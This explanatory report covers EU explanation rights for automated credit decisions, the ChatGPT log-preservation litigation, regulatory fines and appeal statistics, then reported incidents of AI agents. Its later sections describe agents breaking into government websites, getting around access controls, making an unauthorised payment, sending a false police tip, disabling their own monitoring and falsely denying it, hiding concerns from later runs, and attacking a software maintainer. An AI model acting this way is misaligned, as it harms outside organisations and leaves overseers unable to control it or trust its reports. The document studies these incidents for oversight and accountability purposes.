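In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of an automated decision and its result. Even if the system is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. Providing a formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible.

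That last point matters for AI agents. If a lender answered a request by sending the applicant the agent's complete trace, 30 tool calls and several pages of prompts would probably not count as an explanation. Somebody has to work out which of those steps mattered to the decision.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a company could say "you would have qualified if your income were €200 higher", which is short and easy to understand. However, the company chooses which change to mention. If it tells a woman about her income but leaves out an unpaid debt wrongly recorded as hers, the statement may be true but useless to her.

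The Wiesbaden court was more specific in OQ's case, requiring SCHUFA to rank the factors by their influence on her score, explain why they help predict repayment, and say how changing them would alter the result. SCHUFA must also disclose whether it used data about her neighbourhood. These requirements make it much harder to give a selective explanation, but the court allowed appeals and its judgment doesn't bind courts in other countries.

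### Who weighs the trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that further explanation would reveal trade secrets, and Austrian law generally denied access to data when access would endanger a business secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not permit such a general rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests in that case.

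Suppose a lender refuses someone a loan and says that its list of 40 scoring factors is secret. The lender would give the whole list to the judge, who might let the applicant see the four factors that lowered their score but keep the exact weights and the other 36 factors confidential. The applicant could then challenge the reasons for the refusal, while a competitor would find it hard to copy the model.

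Judges can also check whether an explanation is true. That would have mattered to CK, whose explanation did not match the agency's real assessment. But few judges can test a scoring model without an expert, and the Court did not say who should pay for one. Nor did it say how to weigh an applicant's interest against a company's in a borderline case. The Wiesbaden court found SCHUFA's argument for secrecy weak because the bureau had already announced a new score that consumers could calculate themselves from 12 published criteria. A lender that has never disclosed anything about its model might have a stronger argument.

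### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other news organisations later joined the case. In January 2025, the publishers told the court that OpenAI was deleting output logs, the records of ChatGPT's answers. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

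The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats or make them temporary, according to *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users' deleted chats*. District Judge Sidney Stein called this a "permissible inference" when he refused in June to change the data preservation order (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025).

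This could distort the evidence. Suppose 1,000 of a million chats infringe copyright, and users delete half of those but only a tenth of the others. An expert who counted only the remaining logs would find an infringement rate of about 0.056%, when the true rate was 0.1%.

OpenAI objected that the order harmed its users' privacy. People had deleted chats about their health or marriages expecting them to disappear, and almost none of those chats had anything to do with the lawsuit. Several users tried to intervene, but the court refused because they were not parties. Their objections were serious, and a narrower order might have met the publishers' need. OpenAI could have kept a random sample of the chats due for deletion, which would have corrected the bias while exposing far fewer people.

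The order ended by agreement. According to TechRound, OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs stopped on 26 September 2025, and Judge Wang approved the agreement on 9 October. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) notes that the logs already saved remained available to the publishers, and that OpenAI had to keep data from accounts the publishers had flagged. The general duty had lasted about four and a half months.

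The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. OpenAI offered to search a sample of 20 million anonymised logs and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. In January 2026, Judge Stein upheld an order to produce the entire sample, as the National Law Review reports. In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs that predated its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

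In July, the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI. A lawyer for several of them accused the company of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The motion also alleges that OpenAI concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were objecting to routine practices (Mealey's, 2026, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*). The judge had apparently not ruled on sanctions by early December. The publishers were also still waiting for summary judgment at the start of November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

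These orders rest on American rules about evidence in pending lawsuits, so they offer little guidance on how long a European lender must keep its logs. They do show that a court could order any lender, at short notice, to stop deleting records. The lender could comply only if its engineers had already built a way to suspend automatic deletion.

### Fines by data protection authorities

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery platform Glovo, €5 million in November 2024. The investigation began after a rider died in a road accident during a delivery and the company's system then sent a message deactivating his account. The Garante found that Foodinho had unlawfully processed the data of more than 35,000 riders. Its software assigned orders and could block accounts, but riders had no adequate way to reach a person, give their side or contest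 the result.

The Garante ordered Foodinho to rewrite its deactivation messages and to check its algorithms' results regularly. Those orders may matter more than the fine, which comes to about €140 per rider. The company had already received a €2.6 million fine over its algorithms in 2021, and that had not made it comply.

Two German fines are closer to the loan case. In 2023, Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 after it automatically rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high income and a good credit rating, then gave him only general information about its scoring. In 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for similar failures towards several customers. Both authorities penalised poor explanations, so they did not have to prove that the automated refusals were wrong, which would have been much harder.

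### No ruling yet on the high-risk requirements

The AI Act's rules on logging and human oversight will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027, so courts have had little chance to interpret them. A Bulgarian court in Sofia has nevertheless asked the Court of Justice about the right to an explanation in Article 86. A phone company had sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he argued that the company's automatic calculation of his fees was an automated decision. The Bulgarian court sent 17 questions, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025).

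The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a further request in a dispute between the same parties in December 2025. The judges found it manifestly inadmissible because it did not contain enough information (*YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). In another Bulgarian reference, listed by EU Law Radar, the referring court asks whether an expert's confirmation of an algorithm's result can satisfy Article 86. None of these cases appears to have produced a ruling on what the article means. They may also be poor test cases, because calculating phone bills is not one of the high-risk uses in Annex III.

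The judgments are also an unrepresentative sample. A case reaches judgment only if someone discovers the automated decision, finds a lawyer and pursues the claim for years. The drivers had the support of a non-profit organisation and a trade union, which most people who are refused a loan do not have. Companies may also settle the cases they expect to lose. Judges have therefore said a fair amount about explanations and human involvement under the GDPR, but almost nothing about the limits an organisation should set on an AI agent before it acts.

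### What the loan applicant could now obtain

The woman's position depends first on whether Article 22 covers the refusal of her application. If the agent alone made the decision, it almost certainly does. If an officer approved the refusal, she would argue that the lender drew strongly on the agent's score. The SCHUFA judgment concerned a score that one company sent to another, so a court would have to extend it to a lender that scores its own applicants. That seems reasonable, since the lender could otherwise avoid Article 22 by adding an officer who almost always agrees with the agent.

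| What she asks for | What she could probably get if Article 22 applies |
|---|---|
| Her score and the data behind it | Both, if the lender still has them |
| The reasons for the refusal | A short explanation specific to her |
| What would have changed the result | Probably yes, though the lender may choose which changes to mention |
| The scoring formula | No, but a judge or authority may inspect it |
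| The agent's complete trace | Her personal data in it, but not necessarily the rest |
| A new decision | A review by a person, but no guarantee of a loan |

If a rejected applicant's score counted a debt that was not hers, a good explanation would let her see the error at once. It might read: "You scored 430 points and needed 500. An unpaid debt of €1,900, which the credit bureau recorded in March, lowered your score by 110 points. Without it, you would have qualified."

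In October 2028, however, the lender may no longer be able to write those sentences, because it has to explain the procedure it actually applied in January and it deleted the logs in July. It could run her application through the agent again, but a newer model or a corrected credit report might produce a different score, and the lender could then send her an explanation as misleading as the one CK received. The two judgments give the lender another reason to keep a compact file on each refusal. Neither sets how long to keep it, but a court could still find that the lender had failed to explain its decision.

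## What incidents and usage records show about deployed systems

Few people challenge an automated decision in court, so usage data, appeal statistics and incident reports cover far more cases than court records do. However, the organisations that compile them usually have an interest in the results. Anthropic sells the agent whose users it studied, social media platforms count their own mistakes, and OpenAI decides which of its agents' incidents to publish.

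### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is one of the most detailed public records of everyday oversight. It covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent while it works. Anthropic measured interruptions per turn. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

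| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's explanation is that users who approve every action in advance rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to watch it and stop it when something goes wrong.

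Suppose an agent takes 60 steps to repair a program. One user approves all 60 without reading them. Another approves none, but follows the work and stops the agent when it opens the wrong file. A regulator who counted approvals would rate the first user's oversight higher, although only the second user supervised the agent. Anthropic says in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that repeated requests lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve.

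Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of these requests. Like a low override rate, this figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

It's harder to tell whether the experienced users supervise well. Anthropic examined 500,000 interruptions and found that 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same shares hold for experienced users, those users corrected or informed the agent in only about 3% of turns. Nobody counted the errors they missed, so the share they caught is unknown.

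The experienced users are also unusual. The approval and interruption figures, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

Interrupting an agent also helps only if the user can still prevent or undo the damage. Anthropic separately analysed 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' agents and judged that 0.8% of them, about 8,000, were irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

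Anthropic used its own model to classify these calls, and found that the model sometimes labeled a call as involving a human when none was involved. But a customer's employee may have reviewed the results later, outside Anthropic's view. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. The figures cover only one company's models, and nearly half of the calls concerned software engineering.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can effectively monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because its product is more useful when it stops less often. The data support the claim that approvals are a poor measure of oversight, but they don't show that monitoring catches as many errors as careful approval would. The conclusion is also harder to apply to lending, because a loan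 officer can't check a refusal the way a programmer can check code by running it.

Anthropic's auto mode uses software to screen actions instead of asking the user each time. Willison considers this better than constant approval requests, but notes that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases he discusses. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

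### How often appeals succeed

Since 2024, users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the complaint systems that platforms run under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission. The platforms reversed about 30% of those decisions.

Outside dispute bodies reverse a larger share. The Commission reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, overturned more than three quarters of the platform decisions in its first 1,500 or so rulings. But its figure includes default rulings, which it makes in the user's favour when a platform doesn't supply the disputed content. These rulings don't show that the platform's original decision was wrong.

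The reversal rate is higher still in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover many older Americans. These insurers often require approval before treatment. In 2023 they fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests, according to KFF, a health policy organisation that analysed the figures insurers report to the government. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The data do not show which denials involved AI.

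A reversal rate covers only appealed decisions, though it is easily mistaken for the error rate across all decisions. In a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the claimants alleged that an algorithm used to predict how long patients need care was wrong more than 90% of the time, because more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. They also said that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to make coverage decisions.

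Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applications, ten people appeal and nine of them win. The reversal rate is 90%, but based on the appeals alone, the lender's error rate could be anywhere from 0.9%, if the other 990 refusals were all correct, to 99.9%, if they were all wrong. The true rate is probably below 90%, because people with strong evidence are more likely to appeal, and above 0.9%, because some people with good cases give up.

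In 2023, 11.7% of Medicare denials were appealed and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded, so roughly 10% of all denials were overturned on appeal. For a 2022 report, the US health department's inspector general had reviewers examine a random sample of denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of 2019. They found that 13% of the denied requests for advance approval had met Medicare's coverage rules. The 10% and 13% figures come from different years and measure slightly different things, since an appeal can succeed because a doctor sends a missing document. Even so, 13% is a much better guide to the overall error rate than the 82% success rate of appeals.

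A lender that wants to know its error rate should likewise recheck a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed. Its reversal rate can fall because reviewers are upholding more wrong refusals, so a lower rate does not necessarily mean the lender is improving.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident is one of the best documented because the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. The table follows the chronology in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), except for the date of the technical briefing, which comes from AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

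| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it |
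| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |

Someone had asked an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the safeguards usual in the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. Bounded autonomy failed most clearly, since nothing stopped the agent from breaking into a system during a research task. Human oversight also failed, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed for weeks.

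Traceability partly worked. OpenAI found the breach by searching billions of past training and evaluation runs, which was possible only because it had kept the records. It could then tell the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, but that finding is only as reliable as the logs. The Australian government also learned most of what it knew from OpenAI, whose agent had broken in. According to AsiaOne, officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until the briefing, three months after the event.

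AsiaOne reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach occurred on 18 July, but the tabled documents give 19 June.

The chronology does not show why OpenAI took four weeks to send an email after documenting the breach, or why Australian security agencies failed to detect the intrusion. A government inquiry was due to examine the second question. The agency that received the email also lost time, because OpenAI had sent it to an address meant for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

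### What the agents' written reasoning adds

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 incidents. Most occurred in May or June, and the company discovered or disclosed them months later, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data after getting around a government website's access controls. In another, on 26 June, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

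These were again failures to limit what an agent could do. The records are unusually informative because they include the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. In both cases, that reasoning included the question of whether the action was ethical, and the agent went ahead anyway. Investigators could therefore rule out the simplest explanation, that the agent's reasoning never touched on the problem.

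It is less clear why the agents continued. An automated grader in the hospital case marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect, without consistently flagging the behaviour. In an essay that Forlini quotes, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggests that graders in earlier training rewarded cheating they failed to detect. This is plausible, but the logs of a single run can't confirm it because they don't cover that training.

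Written reasoning is also limited as evidence because it may not reflect what produced the action. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes an earlier OpenAI disclosure about a model that, during training, left notes telling its later runs not to mention a potential concern. An investigator should check an agent's account against records that the agent could not write or edit.

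### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's own review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

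In July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, so it apparently did no harm, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

An approval step before any message to an outsider would have stopped the tip, and Singapore's framework recommends considering one for this kind of action. Oversight after the tip was sent was also slow. Anthropic's records were good enough to link the tip to a particular model, which the police could hardly have done because false tips look much alike. But a record that the model sent the message does not show why it invented information about a murder.

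A two-month delay may matter little for a message already in a spam folder, but it would have mattered a great deal if a detective had questioned somebody because of the tip.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases, on the 3rd and 6th, in which agents doing ordinary programming work had interfered with the systems meant to detect their misbehaviour. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but treated routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had not weakened them.

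Human oversight failed here because people depended on alerts that the agent could affect. Bounded autonomy also failed, since an agent should not be able to change its own controls. The records let OpenAI establish what each agent had changed and, in the second case, that the agent's denial was false. Without them, the user would have had only the agent's own report and no reason to doubt it.

OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. It may have been what the company calls "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too doggedly, or it may reflect a tendency to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions might be enough to correct over-persistence, but not a tendency to evade monitoring. OpenAI is developing tests to distinguish the two. It had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea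 Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), so these two cases were not isolated.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for its business customers, warns that an action may be complete before monitoring identifies a concern, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. It tells customers to preserve the relevant request identifiers, tool calls and application records. A lender whose agent ran on such a service would therefore have to save its own part of the evidence.

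### Rerunning an incident

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The institute says no harm resulted.

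The limits on the test had failed, and the model had attacked a real person. One possible reason was that it had treated the target as part of the exercise. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published in October, the institute replayed the scenario under changed conditions and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

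Replaying the scenario provides much stronger evidence than a log alone, which records only what happened once. Investigators can change one fact, run the scenario many times and compare how often the attack occurs. The results here suggest that the model didn't attack simply because it lacked information about its target. They also show that asking a model whether an action is wrong is a poor way to predict whether the model will take that action.

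Replays also have weaknesses. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much safer they would be outside a test. The institute was also investigating an incident that its own settings had made possible. Anthropic published a separate assessment and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", so there are two accounts to compare.

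The same method would work in the loan case. If the lender had kept the agent's instructions, the credit bureau's answer and access to the same model version, an investigator could rerun the woman's application a hundred times with the other person's debt and a hundred times without it. If the agent refused her 97 times with the debt and four times without it, there would be little doubt that the debt caused the refusal. Both companies deleted their logs in July, so nobody could run that comparison reliably afterwards.

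### What companies leave out

OpenAI created its disclosure framework in September, after admitting that its earlier reports had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The framework is voluntary, as Forlini points out, so the company may still withhold incidents.

Outsiders have already exposed some of the gaps. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki until Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the Hugging Face breach who said OpenAI did not notice it until well after the threat had been contained. These anonymous sources may have their own motives, but OpenAI had obvious reasons not to volunteer either fact.

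The research lab Transluce found further agent activity on US government websites, some of it not clearly attributable to OpenAI (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). For the website's owner, this is a failure of traceability, because the owner can see that something unusual visited but not whose agent it was. If no company claims the activity, it may never appear in an incident report.

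The number of disclosed incidents is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave. OpenAI's 19 reports come from a search of billions of runs, and a company that searched less would have fewer to publish. The concentration in May and June might mean that the agents behaved worse then, or that OpenAI looked harder. Anyone comparing companies would need to know how many runs each one searched, what it looked for and how it decided what to publish.

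Compulsory reporting would not make all incident information public. Under the EU's code of practice, incident reports go to the authorities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The same article reports that 15 US states demanded the preservation of evidence about the Hugging Face breach. This demand may be more useful to investigators than another voluntary report, because it protects records the company might not have chosen to publish.

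### The Commission's questions

In October, the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. The requests concerned OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

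In November, the Commission asked both companies for further details. As Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it wanted to know:

- how many incidents had occurred
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
- whether new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggest

The first question is harder than it looks, because even an honest company can count only what it has detected. The last question may matter most for oversight in the long run. If investigators can no longer learn much from a model's written reasoning, they could have a complete log of an agent's actions after a future incident but not know why it took them.

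Both companies have replied to the Commission, which was still assessing their answers in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The replies do not appear to be public, and the Commission's statement does not make clear whether they cover the November questions as well as the October ones. Formal investigations could open in December or January, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

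Outsiders will find it hard to judge what companies say about their systems. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, such as reported test results. One incident supports their argument, since the Australian government needed OpenAI's help to understand a breach of its own website.

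It is also disputed whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research activities and both breaches happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers questioned the Act's reach in October. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption applies, the EU could have no power under the Act to punish either company for what its agents did to real organisations during testing.
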